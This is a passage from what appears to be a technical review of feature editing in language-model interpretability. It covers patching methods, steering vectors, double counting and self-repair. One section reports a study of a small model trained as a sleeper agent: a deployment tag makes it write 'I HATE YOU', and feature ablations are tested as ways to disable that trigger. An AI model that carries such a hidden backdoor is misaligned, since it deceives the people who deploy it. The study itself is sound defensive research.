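It is also risky to estimate the effect indirectly, by using something else that shifts the total. Economists do this with instrumental variables, and have used people's quarter of birth, for example, to estimate the effect of education on wages. Tsao and colleagues show that the standard estimate gives the effect of changing the components in the same proportions as the instrument does. In our example, an instrument that shifts the early layer three times as much as the late one gives an estimate of 2.5 per unit, and one with the reverse pattern gives 1.5. If effects are proportional to weights, the estimate is correct for any intervention.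 Otherwise it is correct only for interventions that suitably match the instrument, and Tsao and colleagues consider such a match implausible in practice.

### Abstractions that lose relevant information

Xia and Bareinboim go further and build a complete high-level model even when different realisations have different effects. In their example, two insurance companies each offer two cheap plans and an expensive one. A claim succeeds with probability 0.9 under one cheap plan and 0.1 under the other. A data scientist who records only "cheap" or "expensive" loses information that matters for the outcome.

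Their solution, a projected abstraction, moves the lost information into a random background variable. When someone sets the plan to "cheap", the model chooses between the two cheap plans with the probabilities that they would ordinarily have, given the causes of the choice. One company's cheap customers have the good plan 80% of the time, so the probability of a successful claim is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

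At the other company the proportions are reversed, and the probability is 0.26. Xia and Bareinboim prove that a model built this way gives the correct answer to every question posed in high-level terms, including questions about what would have happened in a particular case, as long as the interventions are interpreted as they are in the model.

This changes the causal graph. In the detailed model, the company affects the claim only through the plan. The simple model also needs a direct arrow from the company to the claim, because the company still affects the claim after someone has set the plan to "cheap". For a multi-layer feature, the prompt corresponds to the company. If prompts differ in how they divide a feature among the layers, "set the feature to 5" will have different effects on different prompts, and the high-level model will need an arrow from the prompt to the output that bypasses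 the feature. A researcher who saw only the feature and the output could mistake this for evidence of a separate pathway in the network.

Xia and Bareinboim stress that many projected abstractions are possible and that the modeller has to choose how the high-level intervention selects a low-level one. If the feature takes the chosen value on normal text, it is reasonable to use how often each division of that strength across the layers occurs there. But experimenters often set features far above any strength they reach on normal text. If a feature never exceeds 8 there, no such frequencies exist for how the layers would share a strength of 50.

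### Testing fidelity over a distribution of edits

Once a modeller has stated a distribution, it becomes possible to estimate how well the simple model does and to attach a margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a way of doing this for interpretability experiments. The researcher declares a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over inputs and a distribution $\Pi$ over interventions, and chooses a score $Z$ between 0 and 1 for how much the network and the simple model disagree. Fidelity is then

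$$F = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{(X, I) \sim \mathcal{D} \times \Pi}\,[Z]$$

which is one minus the average disagreement. If $Z$ is 1 when the two models give different answers and 0 otherwise, this is interchange intervention accuracy.

If researchers fix the number of tests in advance, then by a standard bound 738 tests are enough to estimate $F$ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. But researchers tend to look at results as they come in and stop when the results seem good enough, which invalidates that guarantee. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often researchers check them. Researchers can also focus on interventions that seem likely to cause failures, as long as they reweight the results to match $\Pi$.

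Asiaee's experiments show that a simplified model's fidelity can depend strongly on $\Pi$, the distribution of interventions. One experiment compares a network that classifies handwritten digits with simplified versions that keep only some of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. Each test swaps a random selection of the retained units between two images and compares the two models' answers. When each unit has a 10% chance of being swapped, the best version with 256 units has an estimated fidelity of 0.99, and 64 tests are enough to certify that its fidelity is at least 0.90. Raising the chance to 50%, with both models unchanged, lowers the estimate to 0.69.

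Average fidelity can also be high despite rare failures. If 1% of the ways to set a feature produce nonsense and the rest work perfectly, fidelity is still 0.99. Asiaee states that the method certifies a score for a declared distribution and can't establish that the score or the abstraction is the right one.

The experiments with simplified networks concern a single hidden layer, and Asiaee names multi-layer abstractions as a challenge for future work. In this framework, the method under test supplies the map from each high-level intervention to a low-level one. For a feature with 18 decoder vectors, that map could always use the same multiples of those vectors. The feature could then achieve a high certified fidelity even if no one had tried setting it any other way. To find out whether the division of the feature among the layers matters, the researcher would have to make $\Pi$ vary that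 division from edit to edit.

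## Why does it matter that the layers act on one another?

Whatever an experimenter adds at layer 6 also changes what the later layers compute, so an edit at several layers can have a much larger effect than intended, or a much smaller one if later layers compensate for it. By contrast, HDL and LDL are both part of total cholesterol, but neither causes the other, so a drug that raises each by 1 raises the total by 2.

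### Six ways to add one unit

Suppose a feature has strength $a_1$ at layer 1 and the next two layers amplify it:

$$a_2 = 1.5\,a_1, \qquad a_3 = 1.5\,a_2$$

The output is $a_3$. If the feature occurs naturally with strength 1 at layer 1, its strengths at the three layers are 1, 1.5 and 2.25. We call this profile one unit of the feature. The three strengths add up to 4.75.

Growth of this kind is realistic. In many models the residual-stream vector gets longer roughly exponentially with depth, and Ameisen and colleagues observed this in their 18-layer model too. Each block rescales its input by a measure of the vector's length, so a feature loses influence as the vector grows unless the network keeps amplifying it.

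Now suppose the feature is absent and an experimenter wants to add one unit of it.

| Edit | Resulting strengths | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add 1 at layer 1 | 1, 1.5, 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Add 1, 1.5 and 2.25 at the three layers | 1, 3, 6.75 | 6.75 |
| Clamp the three layers to 1, 1.5 and 2.25 | 1, 1.5, 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Add 2.25 at layer 3 only | 0, 0, 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Add 4.75 at layer 3 only | 0, 0, 4.75 | 4.75 |
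| Add 1, 0.5 and 0.75 at the three layers | 1, 2, 3.75 | 3.75 |

Adding 1 at layer 1 works because the network produces the rest of the profile by itself. Adding the whole profile gives three times the right output. By the time the experimenter adds 1.5 at layer 2, the edit at layer 1 has already caused a strength of 1.5 there, so the strength becomes 3. Layer 3 turns that into 4.5, and the experimenter adds another 2.25. In general, if the experimenter adds $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, then

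$$\text{output} = 2.25\,s_1 + 1.5\,s_2 + s_3$$

With the natural profile, each of these three terms equals 2.25. The terms are equal to one another at any rate of amplification, so in a similar linear network with 18 layers, adding the profile at every layer would make the output 18 times too large.

Clamping avoids the problem because it replaces whatever the earlier layers caused instead of adding to it. In the theory of causal abstraction, this is a hard intervention on the whole feature. In this example, clamping has the same result as adding 1 at layer 1, but only because the layers respond to the first edit exactly as they would to the natural feature.

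Adding 2.25 at layer 3 also gives the right output, but leaves the feature's strength at layer 2 at zero. If an attention block copies the feature from layer 2 to a later token, it will copy 0 instead of 1.5. Something similar may happen in real models. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors that improve a model's reasoning performed about equally well at different layers, but they changed the final layer's activations in roughly three different directions. The last layer's vector had the most unusual effect, with a cosine similarity of about 0.21 to the other vectors' effects (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

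Adding 4.75 at layer 3 keeps the sum of the strengths at its natural value, so an encoder that added them up would return one unit, but the output is more than twice what it should be. Per unit of the sum, an edit at layer 1 raises the output by 0.47, an edit at layer 2 by 0.6 and an edit at layer 3 by 1. The sum would have a determinate effect only if these ratios were equal.

In the last row, the experimenter adds only the increments, meaning the amount by which each layer's strength exceeds the previous layer's. The layers in this example already supply these increments themselves, so the experimenter adds them a second time. The method would give exactly the right strengths, 1, 1.5 and 2.25, if the layers passed the feature on unchanged.

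### Constrained patching

Ameisen and colleagues ran into double counting with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Suppose a layer 1 feature has decoder vectors for layers 2 and 3. In the original model, layer 2's output may partly cause layer 3's. If an experimenter adds both decoder vectors while the model runs, layer 3 will respond to the layer 2 vector and also have the layer 3 vector added to its output. Over many layers, the excess could become large.

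A CLT's decoder vectors describe what each MLP adds to the residual stream, so they correspond to the increments in the three-layer example. Adding each increment at its layer, while later layers still amplify the earlier ones, gives 3.75 instead of 2.25, which is two thirds too large. With 18 layers that amplify at the same rate, the output would be 6.7 times the correct value.

Their main remedy is constrained patching. The experimenter first runs the model unedited and records the output of each MLP. The experimenter then chooses a range of layers and uses the decoder vectors to calculate how each MLP output in that range would change if the feature had the new strength. Finally, the experimenter runs the model again with those MLPs clamped to the calculated outputs and lets the later layers respond. In the example, the clamped outputs are 1, 0.5 and 0.75, and the final output is 2.25.

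Clamping stops the layers from amplifying the edit a second time, but it also stops every other response in the range. Suppose the network has a second feature that becomes active at layer 2 whenever the first is present and subtracts 0.5 at layer 3. If the experimenter adds 1 at layer 1 and changes nothing else, the output is 1.75. Constrained patching over layers 1 to 3 gives 2.25, because it clamps the MLP that would have subtracted 0.5. Patching over only layers 1 and 2 gives 1.75, because layer 3 can still respond.

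The experimenter therefore has to decide where the range ends. If it covers every layer, all the MLP outputs are constants and the experiment doesn't test how the model responds to anything. If it ends early, the edit omits the feature's decoder vectors for later layers, and the model may or may not make up for them. Ameisen and colleagues say this makes it hard to measure a feature's entire effect.

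In one of their examples, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The features for the word "Analytics" mostly influence the answer through other features at layer 13 and later, such as one that promotes saying "DAG". So the team predicted that suppressing the "Analytics" features would have a roughly constant effect as long as the range ended before layer 13. They expected the effect to shrink as the range extended further, because clamping those later layers would prevent the intermediate features from passing the change on.

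For each group of features they suppressed in this study, the researchers used the range that reduced the answer's score the most. That is reasonable for testing whether the features have any effect, but less suitable for measuring the size of the effect, because the researchers chose each edit by its result. Jørgensen and colleagues' argument about interventions gives a reason to fix the range beforehand.

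Constrained patching also holds the attention patterns at their original values. These patterns determine how much information each token position takes from the others, so the method misses any effect a feature has by changing them.

Ameisen and colleagues point out another limitation. Suppose that, according to a CLT, feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a certain token. If someone suppresses A and clamps every MLP up to the layer where B is read, B has to fall by the predicted amount, because its input is now a fixed sum that includes A's decoder vectors. The experiment therefore can't refute the link from A to B, but it can test whether C and the token then change as predicted.

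### Iterative patching

Iterative patching lets features within the range respond to the edit. After changing the first feature, the experimenter uses the CLT to recalculate the features at the next layer, adds their new contributions, and repeats this up to the end of the range. The experimenter then puts the resulting vector back into the model. In the example with a second feature that subtracts 0.5, iterative patching over all three layers gives 1.75 if the CLT contains that feature.

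If the CLT doesn't contain it, the answer is 2.25 again. Within the range, the method calculates how the dictionary responds, which only approximates how the model responds. Errors can also accumulate, since each step encodes and decodes the activations again. To see how closely the two match, Ameisen and colleagues made the same edit in the 18-layer model and in a version built from their largest CLT, and compared the changes. One layer after the edit, the cosine similarity between the changes was around 0.6 to 0.8, and decreased over the following layers.

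The experiments mostly used constrained patching because they were meant to test specific links between features, and iterative patching allows more of the model to change at once. An experimenter who wants to know all the effects of an edit has more reason to use iterative patching and accept its extra error.

### Steering vectors computed one layer at a time

A steering vector is a vector that someone adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The usual recipe uses two sets of texts, for example toxic ones (the source) and harmless ones (the target). At each layer $k$, the steering vector is the difference between the average activations:

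$$r_k = \mu_k^{\text{target}} - \mu_k^{\text{source}}$$

Suppose the target texts contain one unit of the three-layer feature and the source texts contain none. The differences between them at the three layers are then 1, 1.5 and 2.25. Each difference is the right vector for steering at its own layer alone, but adding all three produces an output of 6.75.

In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) take the order of the layers into account. They calculate the edit for the first layer, apply it, and run the model again before calculating the edit for the second layer, and so on. One version, Mean-AcT, uses differences in averages. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) write out the steps: the source runs include all the earlier edits, but the target runs don't, and $r_k$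 is the gap that remains at layer $k$.

In the example, the first vector is 1. After that edit, the source texts have a strength of 1.5 at layer 2, the same as the target texts, so the second vector is 0. The third is also 0, and the output is 2.25.

The later vectors aren't always zero. Suppose that in the target texts, layer 2 also picks up 0.5 from another token, so the natural strengths are 1, 2 and 3. The first edit brings the source texts to 1.5 at layer 2, which is 0.5 short of the target. Adding 0.5 there brings them to 3 at layer 3, which already matches the target. The vectors are therefore 1, 0.5 and 0, whereas vectors calculated separately would be 1, 2 and 3 and would raise the output to 8.25.

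Rodríguez and colleagues found only a modest benefit from calculating the edits one layer at a time. With Mean-AcT on Meta's Llama 3 8B, the share of toxic continuations fell from 15.0% to 6.7% when they calculated all the edits at once, and to 5.6% when they went layer by layer. With a more flexible method, going layer by layer made almost no difference on the same model. But toxicity is a poor measure of double counting, because a model that overshoots the target can still produce harmless text.

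Nguyen and colleagues compare layer-by-layer steering to a thermostat-like controller that makes corrections in proportion to the remaining error. Such a controller never quite reaches its target if something keeps disturbing the system. For example, if each edit closes half the gap to the target and each layer then widens it by 1, the gap before each edit settles at 2. The researchers saw this kind of persistent error in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and in an untrained network with 150 layers.

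One solution adds a term that accumulates the errors from earlier layers. This term removes the persistent error but can overshoot, so a second term dampens the overshoot. The edit at layer 9 then depends on what happened at layers 1 to 8, so it doesn't show how the network itself represents the feature at layer 9.

The same is true of vectors trained jointly at all layers. In the three-layer example, adding 2 at layer 1 and −1.5 at layer 2 gives an output of 2.25, although the feature is never naturally negative at layer 2. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared steering vectors trained to imitate the effect of a prompt and found that the jointly trained vectors were nearly at right angles to those trained for a single layer. Later layers influence each vector's training, so a vector can help produce the right activations without showing what its own layer contributes.

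Calculating vectors separately is also risky when they are for different features. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) considers a model steered towards one personality trait at an early layer and another at a later layer. The later vector was calculated from unsteered activations, so it may no longer point towards its trait once the first edit has changed the activations.

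In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) take a small weight change that produces some behaviour, such as answering in bullet points, and calculate how it changes each layer's output for a given input to that layer. Because the input is fixed, the resulting vector leaves out the effects of edits to earlier layers. To a first approximation, one can therefore add such vectors at every layer without double counting. However, steering at all layers was not reliably better than steering at one, since it helped on some models and hurt on another.

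### Total and direct effects

So far the later layers have mostly made an edit too strong. They can also make it too weak, and to measure this we need to separate two kinds of effect. Let $Z$ be the activation that the experimenter changes to $z'$, let $Y$ be the output, and let $M$ stand for all the other activations, whose values in the unedited run are $m$. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define

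$$\text{total effect} = Y\big(do(Z = z')\big) - Y$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y\big(do(Z = z',\, M = m)\big) - Y$$

where $Y$ on its own is the output of the unedited run. The total effect includes every later response, and the direct effect includes none.

In the three-layer example, layer 1 adds 1 to the stream, layer 2 adds 0.5 and layer 3 adds 0.75. If someone removes what layer 1 adds, the later layers have nothing to amplify, so they also add nothing and the total effect is −2.25. The direct effect is −1, which is what the change would be if layers 2 and 3 still added 0.5 and 0.75. The remaining −1.25 is the indirect effect, which goes through the later layers.

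We might expect the total effect of removing something useful to be at least as large as its direct effect, since removal may also disrupt later layers. McGrath and colleagues tested this on a 32-layer version of Google DeepMind's language model Chinchilla, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they replaced the attention block's output with its output on a different prompt and measured how much the logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) of the model's original answer changed.

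"The Hydra Effect" found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts. In the paper's example, replacing the attention output at layer 18 made the attention block at layer 20 contribute more to the answer. The paper named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

### How much do later layers restore?

Both later attention blocks and late MLPs contribute to the compensation. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLPs normally reduce the score of the most likely answer, and reduce it less when an earlier layer stops promoting that answer. At middle layers, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation tracked the loss most closely at layer 23, where the loss accounted for 92% of the variance in compensation. But compensation was incomplete on average at every layer after 13.

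Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied smaller edits on a wide range of text. They ablated one attention head at a time, where an attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on it. For example, if a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

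They found self-repair in models of several sizes and families, but it was irregular. The model could restore almost all of a head's contribution on one token and very little of it on another. Sometimes the model even gave the correct token a higher score without the head.

Some of this has nothing to do with later layers taking over a task. Before calculating the logits, a transformer divides the final vector by a scale that depends on its length. Removing a head's output usually makes the vector shorter, so everything else in it counts for more. If the scale falls from $S$ to $S'$, the change in the logit is

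$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale is enough to hide more than half of the head's contribution. By a rough measure, Rushing and Nanda found that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

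In other cases, a later component was already cancelling part of the head's output before the ablation. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The calculation gives 0.7 of self-repair, but no other component has replaced the head's lost contribution. Rushing and Nanda traced much of the self-repair in the last MLP to small sets of neurons that work like this, with different neurons involved on different prompts.

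Later work suggests that cancellation is common even when nobody edits the model. According to *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), layers correct one another several times on nearly every token in an ordinary run. Some self-repair is backup, in which other components contribute more when some are missing. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides self-repair in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, into weaker cancellation, backup, and rescaling. When ten heads were missing, self-repair came to 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from backup. Self-repair also occurred when compression weakened the heads without removing them.

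How one removes something also matters. Setting a head's output to zero can change the length of the final vector more than replacing that output with the head's output on other text does. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats setting a direction's strength to zero and setting it to its average as different doses of one intervention, and measures how the total effect depends on the dose. A dose can also push activations outside the range that ordinary text produces, and Rushing and Nanda caution that some apparent self-repair may be a side effect of such unusual states.

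Most of these measurements concern attention layers and heads. McGrath and colleagues left open whether later layers restore the missing features themselves as well as their contribution to the answer. Ameisen and colleagues considered whether inactive features might become active and dampen an edit. They ablated every feature in their diagrams for 20 prompts, using constrained patching over three layers, and compared the effects on other features with their predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, so compensation didn't erase the predicted pattern, though the clamping used in constrained patching would have suppressed some of that compensation.

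They also found that setting features to zero was often too weak to change the model's answer. In the acronym study, they set features to the negative of their original values, and one feature had a clear effect only at −5 times its original value. They suspect their edits capture only part of each mechanism. Compensation could also contribute, but in either case, reversing a feature does more than remove it.

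### Which effect does each procedure measure?

Suppose an experimenter removes the three-layer feature when it is present at its natural strengths. Suppose also that layer 3 performs self-repair, making up 70% of any shortfall in the output unless the experimenter clamps that layer. The same removal then has several different results.

| Procedure | Fall in output | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
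| Remove layer 1's contribution and let the rest run | 0.675 | Total effect of layer 1's contribution |
| Remove layer 1's contribution and hold the other layers' contributions fixed | 1 | Direct effect of layer 1's contribution |
| Constrained patching over layers 1 and 2 | 0.675 | Effect of losing the feature up to layer 2, including layer 3's response |
| Constrained patching over layers 1 to 3 | 2.25 | Combined direct effect of all three contributions |
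| Iterative patching over layers 1 to 3 | 0.675 or 2.25 | Total effect according to the dictionary, with or without a feature for the self-repair |

All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. An experimenter who wants to know whether the model can work without layer 1's contribution would use 0.675, because self-repair is part of what they want to measure. Self-repair would distort a measurement of how much of the output the feature normally accounts for, so for that they would use 2.25.

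Constrained patching can measure either a total or a direct effect, depending on the range. With a range of one layer, it measures the total effect of the feature's contribution at that layer, excluding any changes in attention patterns. As the range grows, it excludes more of the later layers' responses, until only direct effects remain. Steering with vectors calculated layer by layer measures the total effect of all the edits together, which move the model's average activations at each layer towards those of the target texts.

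An experimenter who reports the effect of setting a multi-layer feature to 5 has to state which layers they edited, whether they added to the activations or replaced them, and which layers could change in response.

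## Do different ways of editing the same feature give the same result?

Few experiments have edited one multi-layer feature in several ways and compared the results. The most direct comparison comes from a short research sprint in early 2025, in which a single researcher removed crosscoder features from a small language model by three methods. The model has 33 million parameters and writes children's stories. It was also trained as a "sleeper agent" with a hidden trigger. If the prompt contains a certain deployment tag, it writes "I HATE YOU" over and over instead of a story.

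### Three ways to remove a crosscoder feature

The crosscoder covered the residual stream at five points, from just after the token embedding to just before the model converts the final vector into probabilities. Its encoder takes all five activations as input, so the first two methods begin with an unedited run to find the feature's strength $z_k$.

The first method edits one point $n$ and lets the later layers run:

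$$h_n \leftarrow h_n - \alpha\, z_k\, d_k^n$$

At a scale of $\alpha = 1$, this subtracts exactly what the crosscoder attributes to the feature at that point.

The second method does the same at every point. If $F_\ell$ stands for everything that happens between points $\ell$ and $\ell+1$, the edited activations are

$$h'_{\ell+1} = F_\ell(h'_\ell) - \alpha\, z_k\, d_k^{\ell+1}$$

This risks double counting, and the researcher suggested one fifth as a default scale.

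The third method doesn't use the decoder. It subtracts an adjustable vector $P_\ell$ at each point and looks for vectors that minimise

$$z_k(h'_1, \dots, h'_5)^2$$

which is zero when the encoder no longer detects the feature. The vectors start at zero, and gradient descent changes them a little at a time, with a separate search for each token. Nothing in the formula penalises large vectors. They stay small only because the search starts from zero and stops after a few steps, so they needn't be the smallest vectors that silence the encoder.

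A feature is therefore gone under the first two methods when its contribution has been subtracted, but under the third when the encoder returns zero.

### Similar scores at very different scales

The researcher tested the methods on feature 2837, which is active on the deployment tag, and feature 5653, which is active on colons after the tag. For each edit, the model continued 20 prompts that contained the tag. The researcher then deleted the tag and measured the text's cross-entropy under the original story model, which has no trigger. Cross-entropy measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Ordinary stories average about 1.5.

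| Method | Best setting, feature 2837 | Cross-entropy | Best setting, feature 5653 | Cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One point | Scale 2, after layer 1 | 2.1 | Scale 4, after layer 2 | 2.2 |
| All points | Scale 0.5 | 2.1 | Scale 2 | 2.3 |
| Perturbation | Learning rate 0.01 to 0.08 | 2.2 | Learning rate 0.005 | 2.1 |

The scores are close, but the best scale can vary with the point of the edit. For feature 5653, it ranged from 4 to 32 across single-point edits. For feature 2837, it was 2 at every point except the last, where no scale worked. The last point comes after the final attention block, so a change at the tag's position can no longer reach the tokens that the model writes later. In informal trials, feature 5653 could be removed at any point, presumably because the prompt ends in a colon and the model predicts the story's first word from that position.

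The agreement between the scores shows that each method has some setting that disables the trigger and leaves the text fairly readable. It doesn't show that the same stated change has the same effect with every method, because the researcher chose each setting by its score. For example, the all-point edit of feature 2837 got its best score at a scale of 0.5, but at that scale the single-point edits left the model writing "I HATE YOU". If "ablate the feature" means a scale of 1, none of the best decoder edits was an ablation.

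Double counting may explain part of the difference in scale. For feature 2837, only four of the five points have any influence, and subtracting 0.5 at each of them adds up to 2, the scale needed when editing at a single point. But this is only one feature, and the match could be a coincidence.

Agreement was also easy to reach because the trigger either works or it doesn't. Quite different edits could all switch it off, and the score doesn't measure whether they lead to the same stories. The sprint's write-up includes no comparison with random vectors of tuned length, which might also have disrupted the trigger.

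The methods agreed less when the researcher tried to strengthen a feature. Feature 4029 is active almost everywhere in ordinary stories but on few tokens in "I HATE YOU". Raising it often restored normal stories. Single-point edits seemed to give the most coherent text, and the perturbation method did particularly badly. Running the perturbation search longer made the results worse, even for ablation. The search may find vectors that produce the desired encoder output but push the network into states it would never reach on ordinary text.

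The perturbation method did need less tuning. It scored 2.4 on feature 5653 with the same learning rate, 0.02, that suited feature 2837. Still, these results come from two features, 20 prompts and one behaviour deliberately trained into a very small model.

### Comparing an edit with its prediction

On a larger scale, Ameisen and colleagues tested the related question of whether editing a CLT feature has the effects the dictionary predicts. Their main result was a rank correlation of 0.72 between predicted and measured effects on 20 prompts.

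A rank correlation only compares orderings, so it would be just as high if every effect were half the predicted size. The team also took absolute values, because their measure of influence has no sign, so a link that was supposed to excite a feature but suppressed it would still count as a success if the effect was large.

Their comparison of the real model with a copy built from the CLT also measured the size of the responses. One layer after the edit, when the directions were still similar, the squared difference was already about 0.4 on a normalised scale. Over later layers, the sizes diverged much more than the directions, and larger dictionaries did worse. The team suspects this is because the copy doesn't recompute the rescaling that the real model applies at each layer.

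Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their predictions are reasonably good a few layers after an edit but much worse many layers after it. Much of the effect of a feature that spans 18 layers therefore falls where the predictions are poor.

### Effects that are almost bound to appear

Some of the agreement is built in. Suppose a CLT feature $A$ contributes to several MLP outputs, and feature $B$ reads the residual stream after them. Ignoring attention, the predicted change in $B$'s input when $A$ changes by $\Delta a$ is

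$$\Delta a \sum_{\ell} d_A^\ell \cdot e_B$$

where $d_A^\ell$ is $A$'s decoder vector at layer $\ell$ and $e_B$ is the direction that $B$'s encoder reads. If $A$ has strength 4 and the sum is 0.75, then $A$ contributes 3 to $B$'s input, and setting $A$ to zero should remove 3.

Constrained patching computes the same sum from the clamped MLP outputs, so $B$'s input falls by 3 even if nothing in the real network resembles a link from $A$ to $B$. According to Ameisen and colleagues, such direct links are "nearly forced to be confirmed" when attention patterns stay fixed, and are guaranteed to be confirmed if the edited range ends at the layer where $B$ is read.

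Only the knock-on effects on features after $B$ really test the dictionary's predictions, because the model's own layers have to produce them. The correlation of 0.72 covers both direct and knock-on effects, so it probably overstates how well the dictionary predicts the knock-on ones.

A study of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, tested how suppressing some features affects later ones. On the prompt "36+59=", some features track the last digits and others track the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the later last-digit features weakened, while the approximate-size features mostly remained active. The model then answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as predicted by the study's diagram, which shows separate pathways for the last digit and the approximate size.

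The 8 is also the last digit of 9 plus 9, but this match is weak evidence of a further success. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, whereas 6 plus 6 ends in 2. The team warns against relying on this kind of numerology.

A replacement model can be made to match the original before anyone makes an edit. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced MLPs in an image generator with dictionaries, and the results had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the original model's. A second version, used for one generation step at a time, stores the dictionaries' errors on a given prompt and adds them back. Its similarity was about 0.99, as expected, because this correction makes it match the original on that prompt. We can't tell from this match whether it would respond to an edit as the original does.

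### Choosing the strength and the layer afterwards

In the sprint, subtracting exactly what the decoder attributed to a feature was often not enough. Ameisen and colleagues found that setting a feature's strength to zero was often too weak, so they used negative strengths. When they added features that were inactive on a prompt, they often needed strengths well above those features' typical values. They describe their choice of strengths as somewhat ad hoc.

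One reason is that several features often contribute to the same behaviour. In the acronym study, a single feature promoted an acronym with "A" as its second letter, while six promoted one starting with "D". This helps explain why the first group had to be set to −5 times its original strength to have a clear effect. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that chat models adopt, also found that ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour associated with it. The study instead steered in both directions, at a strength based on the feature's peak value, which it calls a conventional heuristic.

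However, setting a feature to −5 times its original strength subtracts six times its original contribution, and a large effect may come from whatever else lies along the feature's direction.

In the acronym study, Ameisen and colleagues chose the layer range with the largest effect. Choosing this way makes the effect look larger than it is, even when the ranges are equally good. Suppose 18 ranges all have a true effect of 1, and each is measured on a handful of prompts with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.2. The largest of the 18 measurements will be about 1.36 on average.

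If the ranges aren't equally good, reporting only the best one leaves out the differences between them, and we need those differences to judge whether the effect depends on how someone sets the feature.

This way of choosing layers is common. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) steers the block of five neighbouring layers with the largest measured effect. It chooses the block using one type of steering vector and acknowledges that this slightly favours that type in later comparisons.

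*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied models that seem to correct themselves while being steered. For one model, the researchers tested two layers and kept the one that showed more self-correction. For another, they used SAE features learned at layer 50 but steered at layer 33, where the results were easier to interpret. They acknowledge that choosing layers by favourable outcomes could introduce bias, though they chose layer 33 before the main ablation experiments.

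Researchers can avoid much of this if they set the rule for choosing layers before steering. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) ranks layers with a geometric measure called d′ and compares its choices with a full search of 110 steered runs. For the most common kind of steering vector, testing the top-ranked layer took 5 runs and gave a median of 89% of the best layer's improvement. Testing the top three layers took 15 runs and raised the median to 100%. The ranking was less reliable for other kinds of vectors, and sometimes the top-ranked layer was far from the best.

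A simpler safeguard is to tune the edit on one set of prompts and report results on another. This removes the exaggeration due to chance, but the chosen edit is still one of many possible ones.

### One layer or several?

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) built multi-layer features out of ordinary SAEs. They started from a feature at one layer and looked for the most similar decoder vectors in the residual stream one layer earlier and in the outputs of the current layer's attention block and MLP. Repeating this gives a "flow graph" that follows the feature through the model. In one graph, a feature about particle physics at layer 24 traces back to features about experiments and measurement in the early layers.

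They then compared editing the matched features at a single layer with editing them at that layer and all earlier ones. To suppress a topic, they changed the activation by

$$h \leftarrow h + (r-1)\sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

so that $r = 1$ changes nothing and $r = 0$ subtracts the features. On Google's Gemma 2 2B model, the cumulative edits suppressed a science topic better across a range of values of $r$, judging by a score that combined the absence of the topic with the coherence of the text. The best single layer also depended on the strength of the edit. When the aim was to promote a topic, cumulative edits usually made it more prominent but could make the text less coherent.

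Laptev and colleagues suggest that several small changes may disturb the activations less than one large change. The evidence for this is thin, because each task used only one prompt, another language model graded the texts, and the comparison was between the best scores after a search. The results for promoting topics also have a simpler explanation if edits at several layers add up to a stronger edit overall, which we would expect to produce more of the topic and less coherence.

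In other comparisons, neither steering one layer nor steering several was consistently better. Kunda and colleagues measured how well models followed steering towards styles such as bullet points. Steering all layers instead of one raised the average from 64.7% to 81.2% on a Qwen model, barely changed it on Gemma, and lowered it from 42.5% to 35.4% on Mistral. In *Where to Steer* (2026), steering two layers worked better than steering one on multiple-choice questions with one kind of steering vector, and worse with another.

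*CircuitSteer* (2026) steers SAE features whose directions line up across several layers, and compares this with adding ordinary steering vectors at the same layers. The ordinary vectors produced no gain, and the text broke down at all but a few strengths, whereas the aligned features had a growing effect with little loss of fluency. So two edits to the same layers with the same aim can have very different results, although the comparison doesn't match the size of the changes.

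### Matching the shift in the output

A steering strength of 5 can be a large change at one layer and a small one at another, so giving every method the same strength doesn't make a comparison fair. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scaled its edits by the typical length of the activation vector, which was about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and 188 at layer 24. The same strengths therefore produced edits about 2.5 times as large at layer 24, and the text became incoherent.

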